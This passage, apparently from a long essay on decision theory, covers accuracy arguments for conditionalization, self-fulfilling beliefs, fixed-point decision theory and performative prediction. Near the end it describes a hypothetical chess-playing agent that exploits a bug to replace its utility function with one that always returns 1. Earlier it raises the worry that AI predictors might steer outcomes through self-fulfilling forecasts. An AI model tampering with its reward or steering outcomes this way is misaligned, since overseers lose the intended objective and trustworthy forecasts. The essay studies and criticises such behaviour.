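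Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a man who wakes up on a roof with a rifle and no memory. A despot is about to speak in the square below, and three government snipers are aiming at him. The man thinks that if he has the nerve to shoot, he is probably a vigilante whose plan the despot's guards have already discovered. Shooting would then be evidence of extra security, and so of the despot's survival. But one more shot raises the chance of the despot's death either way, from about 48 to 49 percent with extra security and from 99.9 to 99.98 percent without it. If the man wants the despot dead, causal decision theory favors shooting and evidential decision theory favors holding fire.

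Beliefs can produce the same conflict. Suppose most confident prospectors grew up near rich fields and inherited land there. A prospector who doesn't know his own history has a credence of 0.5 that there is oil. He thinks the probability of oil is 0.8 given that he ends up with a credence of 0.9, and 0.5 given that he stays at 0.5. On the evidential calculation, moving to 0.9 has an expected quadratic penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for staying. The causal calculation keeps the probability of oil at 0.5, because his confidence doesn't affect whether there is oil, so moving has an expected penalty of 0.41.

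Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, writes out both calculations. Let c be the agent's present credences, q the credences it might adopt, and I(q, w) the penalty for q if the world is w. The evidential expected penalty is

Σ_w c(w | the agent adopts q) I(q, w)

For the causal version, the agent considers every complete hypothesis k about what would happen if it adopted each set of credences. Writing w(k, q) for the world that would result from adopting q if k is true, the causal expected penalty is

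Σ_k c(k) I(q, w(k, q))

In Imps, both formulas give 1 + 3x − 1.5x², because Emily's belief affects the children and she knows exactly how. She should take the bribe under either formula.

The two also agree about Leap, Greaves's example of a belief that helps to make itself true. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. If he adopts a credence of x, his expected penalty is

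x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at both ends. If Bob is certain that he will succeed, or certain that he will fail, he will be right. On both calculations he should be certain of one outcome, but it doesn't matter which.

Greaves says she is torn about Leap. Only certainty is guaranteed to match the truth perfectly, but any credence Bob adopts will match his chance of success, which seems to be all one could ask of a credence. She is also torn about Imps, though there she is much more strongly drawn to following the evidence. According to Konek and Levinstein, she takes such cases to show that our ordinary idea of rational belief is not about the consequences of believing.

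### Carr's dilemma

The bribe seems to contradict Greaves and Wallace's theorem, but Carr explains that the theorem uses a different quantity. With penalties in place of utilities, it is

Σ_w c(w) I(q, w)

Here the probability of each world stays the same whichever credences the agent adopts. Suppose Emily believes what she sees, a child on the grass, and has a credence of 0.5 that each of the ten summerhouse children will come out. By this calculation, her expected penalty is 2.5 if she keeps her credences and 6 if she takes the bribe, with 1 for the child on the grass and 0.5 for each of the others. The calculation leaves out that all ten children will come out if she takes the bribe.

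Carr's own example resembles Leap. A yoga teacher who is always right tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Suppose your credence conditional on this information was 0.5. If you conditionalize, your credence stays at 0.5. If you want the lowest expected penalty on either the causal or the evidential calculation, you should move to 0 or 1. The fixed calculation supports staying at 0.5, because the expected penalty is 0.25 for that credence and 0.5 for certainty of success.

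But you know that if you become certain of success, you will be perfectly accurate. If you already know what a quantity will be, your expectation of it should be the same number, so the expected penalty of certainty should be 0. The fixed calculation measures how close a mathematical function is to the truth, averaged over possible worlds that include many where nobody has the corresponding credences. Carr concludes that it can't give the expected accuracy of a person's credences.

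She finds the same problem in arguments from dominance. In the usual sense, a credence of 0.5 in the handstand is dominated, because certainty of success or certainty of failure would be more accurate whatever else is true. James Joyce's dominance argument for coherent credences doesn't rule out the 0.5 credence, because the argument also compares credences in worlds where the agent doesn't adopt them. Certainty of success scores badly in a world where the handstand fails, although the handstand would never fail if the agent were certain of success.

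Defenders of the accuracy arguments therefore face a dilemma. They can count the effects of believing, which fits the idea that belief aims at accuracy, but they must accept bribes and give up conditionalization in some cases. If they ignore those effects, they can keep conditionalization but can no longer justify it by saying that it brings the agent's beliefs closer to the truth.

Michael Caie accepts the first option, even where it leads to incoherent credences. In Carr's version of his argument, you will manage the handstand only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total penalty of 0.25. Any credences that sum to 1 have a total penalty of at least 0.5. Caie prefers examples of beliefs that refer to themselves, where the dependence is logical rather than causal.

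Carr thinks little follows from a case in which every option looks bad, and she finds the self-fulfilling handstand more revealing. It seems perfectly reasonable to be uncertain whether you will manage the handstand. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the sort of person who stays uncertain in such situations, and what the teacher told you favors neither success nor failure. It would be strange if this evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

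Selim Berker makes a related point with a patient who will recover if she believes she will, although 80 percent of people with her illness don't recover. He argues that rational belief doesn't therefore require her to expect to recover. He mainly criticizes the view that a belief's standing depends on how well the way of forming it actually leads to truth, and Carr extends the worry to expected accuracy.

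Measuring how close a credence is to the objective chance, instead of to the truth, doesn't avoid the dilemma. It would permit every credence in the self-fulfilling handstand. But Carr describes a case where the chance will be 0.79 if you adopt a credence of 0.79, and will be 0.5 higher or lower than any other credence you adopt. Only 0.79 would match the chance, yet the evidence hardly supports 0.79 in particular. As with a bribe, you would still be rewarded for adopting a credence for reasons other than the evidence.

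Carr chooses the second option, which preserves conditionalization, but admits that it leaves a serious gap. The fixed calculation can recommend credences that the agent knows are less accurate than others it could have had, so anyone who uses it needs to explain why it matters. Without that explanation, the proofs show that conditionalization maximizes a certain quantity but give no reason to maximize it.

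The gap also arises without mind-reading children, because the truth of an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs always depends on what it believes. Suppose a prospector gives a 50 percent chance to ending up with a credence of 0.9 in oil. Whatever credence he ends up with, he would be more accurate if he were also certain that he had it. But the fixed calculation gives an expected penalty of 0.5 to being certain that he will have the 0.9 credence, and only 0.25 to staying at 50 percent. Carr points out that such a rule can even permit someone to be certain both that there is oil and that he doesn't believe there is.

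Requiring perfect self-knowledge would rule out these cases, but she thinks that requirement is too strict. People can get evidence that they are wrong about their own minds, and a reasonable person should sometimes take it seriously.

### Judging a belief and judging the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reply that the dilemma conflates two questions: how well a credal state (the agent's whole set of credences) fits the world, and how much accuracy the agent would produce by adopting it. They think only the fit matters for whether a belief is rational.

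They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, so matching the world is what makes them good. Changing the world to match a belief is a different kind of achievement, even if the belief ends up just as accurate.

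Konek and Levinstein use the causal calculation to evaluate the act of adopting credences and, in ordinary cases, the fixed calculation to evaluate the state of having them. This lets us interpret Carr's uninterpreted quantity as the agent's estimate of how well a possible state fits the world as it is. The agent can make that estimate for a state it doesn't occupy, much as one can check a map against a city without using the map to get around.

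Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. All ten summerhouse children are coming out and the first child is still in front of her. A state that assigns 1 to all eleven claims would therefore have a penalty of 0, while hers has a penalty of 1, so she should regard the other state as more accurate. But if she adopted it, each summerhouse child would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would be 5. She can judge that the other state describes the world better than hers without wanting to adopt it.

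On this account, an agent's beliefs are irrational if, given its evidence, it ought to prefer some other credal state to its own. Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe. Bob is rational whatever credence he has, since it will match his chance of success.

However, the verdict on Emily needs a further principle. After taking the bribe, she is certain that no child is in front of her and that the other ten will come out. By her own credences, her state has an expected penalty of 0 and the accurate state has an expected penalty of 1, so she ranks her false belief first. Konek and Levinstein therefore require an agent to estimate accuracy using the objective chances it knows when these conflict with its credences. Emily's evidence still guarantees that the child is there, so by that standard her state does worse than the accurate one.

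The principle bases the evaluation on beliefs that don't come from her present credences. It works because she still has the evidence, even though she no longer believes what it shows. If taking the bribe also erased her memory of the child, she couldn't detect the mistake. Konek and Levinstein accept that their principle isn't fully general, because someone could construct a bribe that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

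Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, use a similarly odd person to challenge Joyce's argument for strict propriety, which assumes that every coherent set of credences could be the rational one for someone to have. This person is certain that a claim has an objective chance of 1, but has a credence of 0 in the claim. These credences are coherent, but learning the chances could never make them reasonable. As with the bad priors discussed earlier, the person still expects their own credences to do better than any others under a strictly proper score.

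Konek and Levinstein's account has other drawbacks. Emily must knowingly give up accuracy, accepting an expected penalty of 2.5 when she could have had 1. They compare her with someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. A reliable way to match the gift to the partner's desires is to buy socks and slip the partner a pill that creates a desire for socks. Paying attention to what the partner already wants may produce fewer perfect matches, but it is a better way to choose a gift.

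The account also leaves some agents with no rational option. In one version of Greaves's Promotion case, Alice's insecure boss will certainly promote her if her credence that he will is below 0.5, and certainly won't if it is 0.5 or more. In the first case she should prefer a credence of 1 that she will be promoted, and in the second she should prefer a credence of 0. Konek and Levinstein blame the situation, not their account, which is consistent but doesn't help Alice much. They give a practical parallel in which two buttons detect a woman's preferences, and one she doesn't prefer always pays her more.

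Carr objects to an earlier proposal by Joyce that also evaluates the choice of a belief separately from the belief itself. The separation is plausible for Caie's incoherent credences, because one might advise someone to adopt them and still criticize them. But if you become certain that you will do the self-fulfilling handstand, your new credences are coherent and correct. Only the update is left to criticize, on the grounds that you should have conditionalized and stayed at 0.5. Someone who defends the separation would therefore have to recommend and criticize the same update.

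Konek and Levinstein can avoid the contradiction by treating the recommendation as practical and the criticism as epistemic. But their test of credal states gives no grounds for the criticism, because every credence passes the test in such a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes epistemic norms as governing how people respond to evidence as well as the resulting beliefs. If conditionalization is a requirement on how people respond to evidence, a test of the resulting state alone can't establish that requirement here.

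### Counting practical effects

Konek and Levinstein regard the choice to adopt a belief as practical, even if the agent cares only about accuracy. Such an agent would also have a reason to build a particle collider or read her sister's diary, since both could make her beliefs more accurate, but nobody would call her beliefs irrational because she left the diary alone. Carr also sets practical benefits aside, noting that people may find certainty about the handstand appealing just because they would like to be able to do one.

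So neither reply gives an agent a reason to ignore the effects of its beliefs when it works out their utility. In Leap, certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally accurate, but only the first gets Bob across. Berker's patient has an excellent practical reason to expect to recover, if she can bring herself to expect it, whatever her evidence supports.

The value of a belief scheme, V_P(s) = E_P[U | the agent runs s], includes the effects of holding a belief on what is true, but the condition "the agent runs s" can be read evidentially or causally. Take the prospector who may have grown up near a rich field. If he runs a scheme that gives him a credence of 0.9, drilling is worth 6.8 on the evidential reading. On the causal reading it is worth 2, the same as if he stays at 0.5, since he drills either way. To compare its belief schemes, an agent has to choose one of these readings,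 and the theorems about fixed beliefs don't settle which.

In the bank's case the two readings agree, because the prospector's confidence causes the bank to lend to him. Suppose he has a 0.3 chance of striking oil with his old rig and a 0.5 chance with the one he could buy with a loan. The bank lends only to people with a credence of at least 0.9, and he can't fake it. If he keeps his credence of 0.3, he leaves and gets 0. If he raises it to 0.9, he gets the loan and drills, which is worth 2. The fixed calculation gives the change a value of −1.2, because it leaves out the loan.

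The new credence is still too high, since the chance of oil is only 0.5 even with the better rig. Its expected quadratic penalty is 0.41, compared with 0.21 for keeping his old credence. The excess confidence does no harm if drilling is his only decision. But suppose that, once he has the loan, someone offers him a ticket for 16 that pays 20 if he strikes oil. With a credence of 0.9, he values it at 18 and buys it, although he loses 6 on average. Becoming confident is now worth −4 in total, so he should turn down the bank's bribe if he expects an offer like this.

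He has to work this out before he changes his mind. Afterward, he will think the ticket is a bargain.

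## Can the agent choose only among beliefs that would prove accurate?

The prospector will overpay for the ticket because his new credence is too high. An agent could avoid such mistakes by considering only credences that would be accurate if it adopted them, then choosing among those by utility. Scott Garrabrant came up with this rule. Mennen's *When wishful thinking works* (2018) explains it, and Demski's *FixDT* (2023) develops it under the name fixed-point decision theory.

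### Beliefs that make themselves true

If the agent adopts credence p in a claim, the claim will be true with some probability f(p). The credence is accurate if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f. Demski states the rule as two constraints. The agent must adopt a fixed point, and it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

In the plain drilling problem, the agent's credence doesn't affect whether there is oil. If the probability of oil is 0.3, then f(p) = 0.3 for every p, and the only fixed point is 0.3. So the agent can't choose to be certain of oil, though it could when each scheme was scored by its own beliefs.

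The rule gives the agent a choice only if its belief affects the outcome. In Mennen's example, a pill that a patient knows to be a placebo will still cure her if she believes it will. Suppose her chance of recovering is

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

where p is her credence that she will recover. Setting f(p) = p and rearranging gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If recovering is worth 1 and staying ill is worth 0, these credences have expected utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. She should be certain that she will recover, and she will then be right.

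A patient who didn't know f might reach a fixed point by trial and error, repeatedly moving her credence to the rate at which people with that credence recover. If she starts at 0.6, she moves to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and approaches 1. If she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, and approaches 0. The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby credences because the slope of f, 6p(1 − p), is 0 there, so a small gap between her credence and the fixed point nearly disappears at the next step. The fixed point at 1/2 repels nearby credences because the slope there is 1.5, so each step widens the gap. Under Garrabrant's rule, the patient can pick 1 directly, wherever she starts.

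The rule also settles some earlier cases. Every credence is a fixed point for Bob at the edge of the chasm, so the rule allows him any of them, and he should choose certainty of success because it gets him across. Emily can't take the bribe in Imps, because the child is on the grass whatever she believes.

Demski replaces the usual prior with a function like f, because if an agent starts with ordinary probabilities, it is a matter of luck whether it starts out believing that the placebo works, and it is then stuck with the result. But f is still a belief about the world, and it may be wrong. Suppose the patient thinks she has a 0.2 chance of recovering whatever she believes. Her only fixed point is 0.2, but if the formula above is correct, her chance with that credence is about 0.10. The rule guarantees accuracy only by the agent's own account of how its beliefs affect the world, so f now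 serves as the evaluating beliefs.

### Does an accurate belief always exist?

Economists faced this question long before Garrabrant did. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could make reliable economic forecasts in public, because people would react to a forecast and change the outcome it predicted. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

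We can see why by drawing a square with the credence along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The fixed points are on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A continuous curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square must meet the diagonal. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of claims. It says that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point, and the probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities form such a set. There may be only one fixed point, though, and the agent may value it very little.

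If f, the function from an agent's credence to the resulting chance, is discontinuous, it may have no fixed point, which is a credence equal to the chance it produces. For example, Alice's chance of being promoted by her insecure boss is 1 if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so no credence she could have would match her chance.

Mennen fills in the jumps. At 0.5, the filled-in function takes every value between 0 and 1, including 0.5. Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to functions that can take a convex set of values at one point, guarantees that the filled-in function has a fixed point. But a credence of exactly 0.5 would still be inaccurate for Alice, because the boss wouldn't promote her. Mennen therefore adds a small random error that the agent doesn't know. If the error is equally likely to put Alice just below or just above 0.5, she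 gets the promotion half the time, and her credence is very nearly accurate.

Demski prefers to require that f be continuous. He points out that f represents how the agent forms its beliefs, not how the world works, so continuity can express a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. Alice might think that her chance of promotion falls steeply, but not instantly, as her credence passes 0.5. She then has a fixed point, but if the boss actually reacts to a sharp threshold, the fixed point is accurate only according to her model of him. The economists' 1954 result has drawn a similar objection. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think that societies don't react continuously to forecasts, and that the result therefore rarely applies.

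Another approach is to change what the forecast is about. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who will impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. There will be few cases if they do and many if they don't, so every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can correctly say there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing.

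The prospector can do the same with the bank. His chance of oil is 0.3 without the loan and 0.5 with it, and he can believe both no matter how confident he is. The patient has no such intermediate step, because her recovery depends directly on her credence. She could make a separate forecast for each credence she might adopt, but that list of forecasts is f itself. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions that can occur from those that are also correct for conditions that never will. The patient can check f only at the credences she actually adopts.

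### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

We can treat ordinary choice as a special case of choosing a belief. Suppose an agent always acts the way it believes it will. If its credence that it will drill is q, it drills with probability q, so every q is a fixed point and the agent can choose any of them. With a credence of 0.3 in oil, drilling is worth −1.2, so the expected utility is −1.2q and the best choice is q = 0. With a credence of 0.5, the expected utility is 2q and the best choice is q = 1. As Mennen points out, this gives the usual rule of taking the act with the highest expected utility.

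The agent's credence in oil also has to be a fixed point, but the rock determines its value. An agent using this rule therefore doesn't need a list of its possible actions. It controls whatever parts of the world respond to its credences and has to accept the rest. Demski says typing and stationing troops are the same kind of thing on this view, because his fingers respond to what he expects them to type and troops respond to where a general expects them to go.

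Mennen thinks the rule also helps explain why people randomize in games. Suppose drilling is worth 10 to either of the two prospectors who share a small reservoir if he drills alone, and −6 to each if both drill. If each knows that the other will drill with probability q, drilling is worth 10 − 16q, so both will drill if q is below 0.625 and neither will if it is above. The probability that each drills therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 0.625. Filling in the jump gives a fixed point at 0.625, where drilling and leaving are equally good. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

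Each prospector expects to gain nothing at that equilibrium. But if they think so alike that any probability one adopts is also the other's, every q is a fixed point. Each then expects q(10 − 16q), which peaks at about 1.56 when q = 0.31. Demski describes a similar case in which two agents cooperate because each believes their probabilities of cooperating are linked. He considers this little better than what evidential decision theory already offers, since nobody has shown that agents would learn to cooperate this way.

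### Useful beliefs that would be false

Why should the agent consider only fixed points, if another credence would lead to a better result? Suppose that a weaker placebo gives the patient a chance of

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only fixed point is 0.4, so she has a 40 percent chance of recovering under Garrabrant's rule. If she were certain of recovering, her chance would be 70 percent.

Mennen answers that she can't choose certainty for that reason. If she chooses it because it would give her a 0.7 chance, she is relying on an estimate of 0.7, so her real credence is 0.7. The placebo responds to that credence and gives her a chance of only 0.55. If she then accepts 0.55 as her estimate, her chance falls to about 0.48, and further revisions bring it closer to 0.4.

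This argument assumes that the belief guiding her choice is the same one that affects her recovery. That seems right for someone who has to choose and believe at the same moment, but an agent can also choose with one belief and be affected later by another. The prospector could pay a hypnotist to raise his credence to 0.9 before he sees the bank. He would decide using his old credence of 0.3 and correctly value the change at 2. He never has to believe something while thinking it false. An engineer choosing a robot's beliefs could make the same calculation. Mennen's argument therefore limits what an agent can believe knowingly, but it doesn't show that accurate beliefs are always the most useful.

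The only fixed point in the bank's case is 0.3, so under Garrabrant's rule the prospector gets no loan and gives up the gain of 2. But his beliefs remain a good guide to decisions he hasn't foreseen, such as whether to buy the ticket for 16. This matters more to an agent with a long and unpredictable life than to one that will make a single decision.

Some philosophers would exclude the prospector's confidence for a different reason. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) argues that when a belief would make itself true, we should believe whatever would be best if true. Evidence can't settle what the person should believe in such a case, because she will be right whichever way she decides. Antill rejects pragmatic reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief. But he thinks optimistic reasons, which show that it would be good for the belief to be true, can be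 grounds for a self-fulfilling belief, because the person is deciding what will be true rather than discovering it.

The prospector's loan is a benefit of having the belief, so it gives him only a pragmatic reason. The patient with the stronger placebo has an optimistic reason to believe that she will recover, and Antill would consider it an epistemic failing if she didn't believe it. Garrabrant's rule also favors that belief, but the two views can disagree. Suppose a relative will leave her a fortune only if she is certain that she won't recover, and she values the money more than her health. Both certainties are still fixed points. If her utilities include the money, under Garrabrant's rule she should expect the illness to continue, but on Antill's view the money gives her no reason to believe that. Antill's account also covers only beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, so it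 doesn't apply to the weaker placebo, which only improves her chances.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Accuracy itself can favor a credence that isn't a fixed point. With the weaker placebo, the patient's possible credences include these three:

| Credence in recovery | Chance of recovery | Expected quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

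Certainty of recovery is best for her health, and 0.4 is the only credence that matches her chance of recovery. But certainty that she will stay ill has the lowest expected penalty. If her credence is p and her chance is f(p), the expected penalty is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))². The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far her credence is from the chance. Moving from 0.4 to 0 adds 0.04 to the second term but lowers the first from 0.24 to 0.16.

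Researchers in machine learning study the same conflict under the name performative prediction. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues started the field in 2020 to deal with predictions that affect the data. For example, drivers may crowd onto a route after a navigation system predicts that it will be fast. Write L(q, r) for the expected penalty of a forecast q when the probability of the outcome is r. The field uses two standards:

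- A forecast p is performatively stable if no other q makes L(q, f(p)) lower, with f(p) held fixed.
- A forecast p is performatively optimal if no other q makes L(q, f(q)) lower than L(p, f(p)).

A stable forecast has the lowest penalty on the data it produces, while an optimal one has the lowest penalty when each forecast is judged on its own data. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that if the score is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, but for every such score there are cases where the only fixed point isn't optimal. If f varies smoothly and is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, an optimal forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is almost never a fixed point. They also show that with two outcomes, one can design scores that make the optimal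 forecast as close to accurate as one likes, if there is a known limit on how steeply f can change. With three or more outcomes, no score can do this in general.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by separating learning from steering. Suppose the patient's credence is 0.4 and she considers lowering it to 0. If her chance of recovery stayed at 0.4, her expected penalty would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. Judged by learning alone, the move would be a mistake. But it also lowers her chance of recovery to 0.2, which cuts the penalty to 0.20. She improves her score by steering toward a more predictable outcome, in this case illness.

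A fixed point can also be a very poor forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters who may randomize can always find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, but that these predictions can have the worst possible penalty. The stronger placebo is an example. A credence of 1/2 exactly matches the chance of recovery it produces, but its expected penalty is 0.25, higher than that of any other credence. Certainty of recovery and certainty of illness both have a penalty of 0.

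Accuracy scores are also a poor way to choose between fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected quadratic penalty, 0.09, although the bank would probably survive after the first and fail after the second. Under Garrabrant's rule, a newspaper that wanted the bank to survive would publish 0.1.

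Whether a forecaster should have such preferences is another question. Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) raises the worry that a machine built to make predictions might produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Oesterheld and colleagues have a similar concern about AI systems that only answer questions. They suggest that the system should hold the event's probability fixed while it picks the best forecast for that probability, then repeat this with the probability that the forecast produces. In the newspaper's case, a starting forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, and a starting forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.9. The system doesn't choose between these fixed points, so what happens to the bank depends on the starting forecast.

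Repeating the process doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case much like Alice's, where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who keeps fitting the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is 1/2, but no single forecast is stable. Even when a single stable forecast exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if predictions strongly affect the data.

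Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random among several forecasts. Suppose it forecasts 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half. Its average penalty is 0.2505, while the best single forecast for the same outcomes would have had a penalty of 0.25. They prove that a forecaster who randomizes can always get as close to stability as it likes, however the world reacts. It only needs to use a learning method whose average penalty approaches that of the best single forecast in hindsight, then choose at random among the forecasts the method has produced. This solution resembles Mennen's small random error, but it guarantees only stability.

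It is harder to confirm that a forecast is optimal than that it is stable. According to Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the data a forecast produces are enough to confirm that it is stable, but to confirm that it is optimal one has to know what every other forecast would have produced. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most researchers in the field therefore look for stable forecasts, though one method first learns how the data respond to forecasts and then calculates the optimum. Garrabrant's rule has the same difficulty. The patient can confirm that 0 is a fixed point by adopting it and staying ill, but she can't tell from this that 1 is also a fixed point, and a much better one.

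### Can the agent learn what its beliefs control?

Demski doubts that an agent could learn f from experience. An agent could fit a curve if it could try different credences and observe the probability that resulted from each. But it observes only whether the patient recovers, not the probability of recovery, and only for the credence she adopted.

An agent that is unsure of f can mix several hypotheses by averaging their outputs. This works well for compatible hypotheses. Suppose one specifies only that the first of two wells has a 1/5 chance of striking oil, and another specifies only that both wells will have the same result. As long as the agent rules out neither two strikes nor two dry holes, any mixture of these hypotheses, whatever the weights, leads it to give each well a 1/5 chance and to expect the same result from both.

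A false hypothesis can also remove the best fixed point. Suppose the patient gives equal weight to the correct f for the stronger placebo and to g(p) = p/2, which says that her chance of recovering is always half of her credence. The mixture is

h(p) = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½(p/2) = p/4 + 3p²/2 − p³

Setting h(p) = p gives either p = 0 or p² − 3p/2 + 3/4 = 0. The second equation has no real solution, so she adopts a credence of 0 and stays ill. This outcome was certain under both hypotheses, so it doesn't count against g. The next time she is ill, she will have the same mixture and make the same choice.

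The outcome depends on how much weight g starts with. If g starts with more than 20 percent, 0 is the only fixed point. If g starts with 10 percent, there is also a fixed point at about 0.94. At that credence, the probability of recovery is 0.99 under f and 0.47 under g, so each recovery roughly doubles the odds in favor of f. A patient who starts slightly suspicious of the placebo will soon learn that it works, but a more suspicious patient never will. AIXI's dogmatic prior had a similar effect, because it made the agent avoid the only actions that could have corrected that prior.

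Garrabrant's rule forbids her from adopting a credence of 0.9 to see what happens, because her chance would then be only 0.71 according to her mixture, and the belief would be too optimistic by her own account. A doctor with records of many patients, some of whom will have been confident and others not, can estimate f from their results without anyone breaking the rule, provided that this patient responds to the placebo as they did. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off of this kind between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

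Demski compares the problem with a known weakness of futarchy, a proposal to base decisions on betting markets that predict their results. Someone who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it will turn out badly. If the bets persuade the decision makers to reject it, nobody finds out whether the bettor was right, and he gets his money back. Demski thinks a decision market designed by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with fixed points.

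He is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. He imagines a setting like logical induction, in which hypotheses gain or lose influence according to how well they predict. Suppose the patient's credence is 0.9. With the stronger placebo, people with that credence recover about 97 percent of the time, so hypotheses pushing her toward 1 gain influence. Near 1/2, people with a credence of 0.55 recover about 57 percent of the time, so hypotheses pushing her back toward 1/2 lose influence. If this is right, an agent can learn the attracting fixed points, provided it gets near them, but not the repelling ones.

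Whether a fixed point attracts doesn't depend on whether it is good. The patient's illness attracts just as strongly as her recovery. Demski also considers a robot whose motor responds to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. An engineer could wire it so that credences of 0 and 1 attract and 1/2 repels, as with the placebo. With the opposite wiring, 1/2 would attract and the robot couldn't learn to switch the motor fully on or off. If the motor copied the credence, every credence would be a fixed point, but none would attract or repel. This same arrangement made ordinary action a special case of the rule, so an agent may have trouble learning that it controls its own actions.

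### Biasing beliefs toward success

Demski considers a repair based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts by predicting its own movements, with its predictions skewed toward success. The skew might make good fixed points attracting. An engineer could build it into the motor, which would take the robot's credences, shift them toward better outcomes and act on the result. Demski objects that the motor would then have to work out which outcomes are better. The more it does this, the more it becomes the real decision maker, and the engineer might as well let it choose the best action given the robot's beliefs in the ordinary way.

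The agent could instead skew its own beliefs. Demski illustrates this with a television network that reports expert forecasts of bank runs. The network knows that its reports can cause runs, so it publishes only forecasts it expects to be accurate. If several would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But there are always about 5 percent more runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100 and sees 105, it honestly raises the next forecast to 105, and about 110 follow. After ten rounds, there would be about 163 runs. The executives therefore tell the reporters to publish numbers 10 percent below their honest forecasts.

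If viewers take the published numbers at face value, this works. The network publishes 90 when its honest forecast is 100, and about 95 runs follow, so the next forecast can be lower. Demski has two objections. The published numbers are no longer anyone's probabilities, so the network has given up the accuracy the rule was supposed to protect. Viewers may also notice the bias and read 90 as 100, in which case 105 runs will follow as before.

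## Would an agent that could rewrite its updating rule keep it?

An agent that can edit its own program can change its updating rule at any time, so a rule it adopts today will last only if its later versions see no gain in replacing it. An agent that conditionalizes expects, given its present beliefs, that no other rule would do better in a single decision. To extend this conclusion to its whole lifetime, the agent has to predict what each rewritten version of itself would do, including what that version would rewrite next.

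### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that makes two choices at every step. It picks an act that affects the world, and it picks the policy that will make its next choice. It can keep its present policy or install another. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ for each step of delay. It values a pair of choices by

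Q = E[u + γV]

where u is the utility of this step and V is the value of everything afterward. The expectation uses the agent's beliefs, which never change in this model except by conditionalizing on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which fill in u and V differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
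|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future | Wants a utility function that is easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it installs | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example of a hedonistic agent is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Under the hedonistic formula, this change is worth 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total, regardless of how the program plays afterward. Scoring the change by the new utility function is the same mistake as scoring each belief scheme by its own beliefs.

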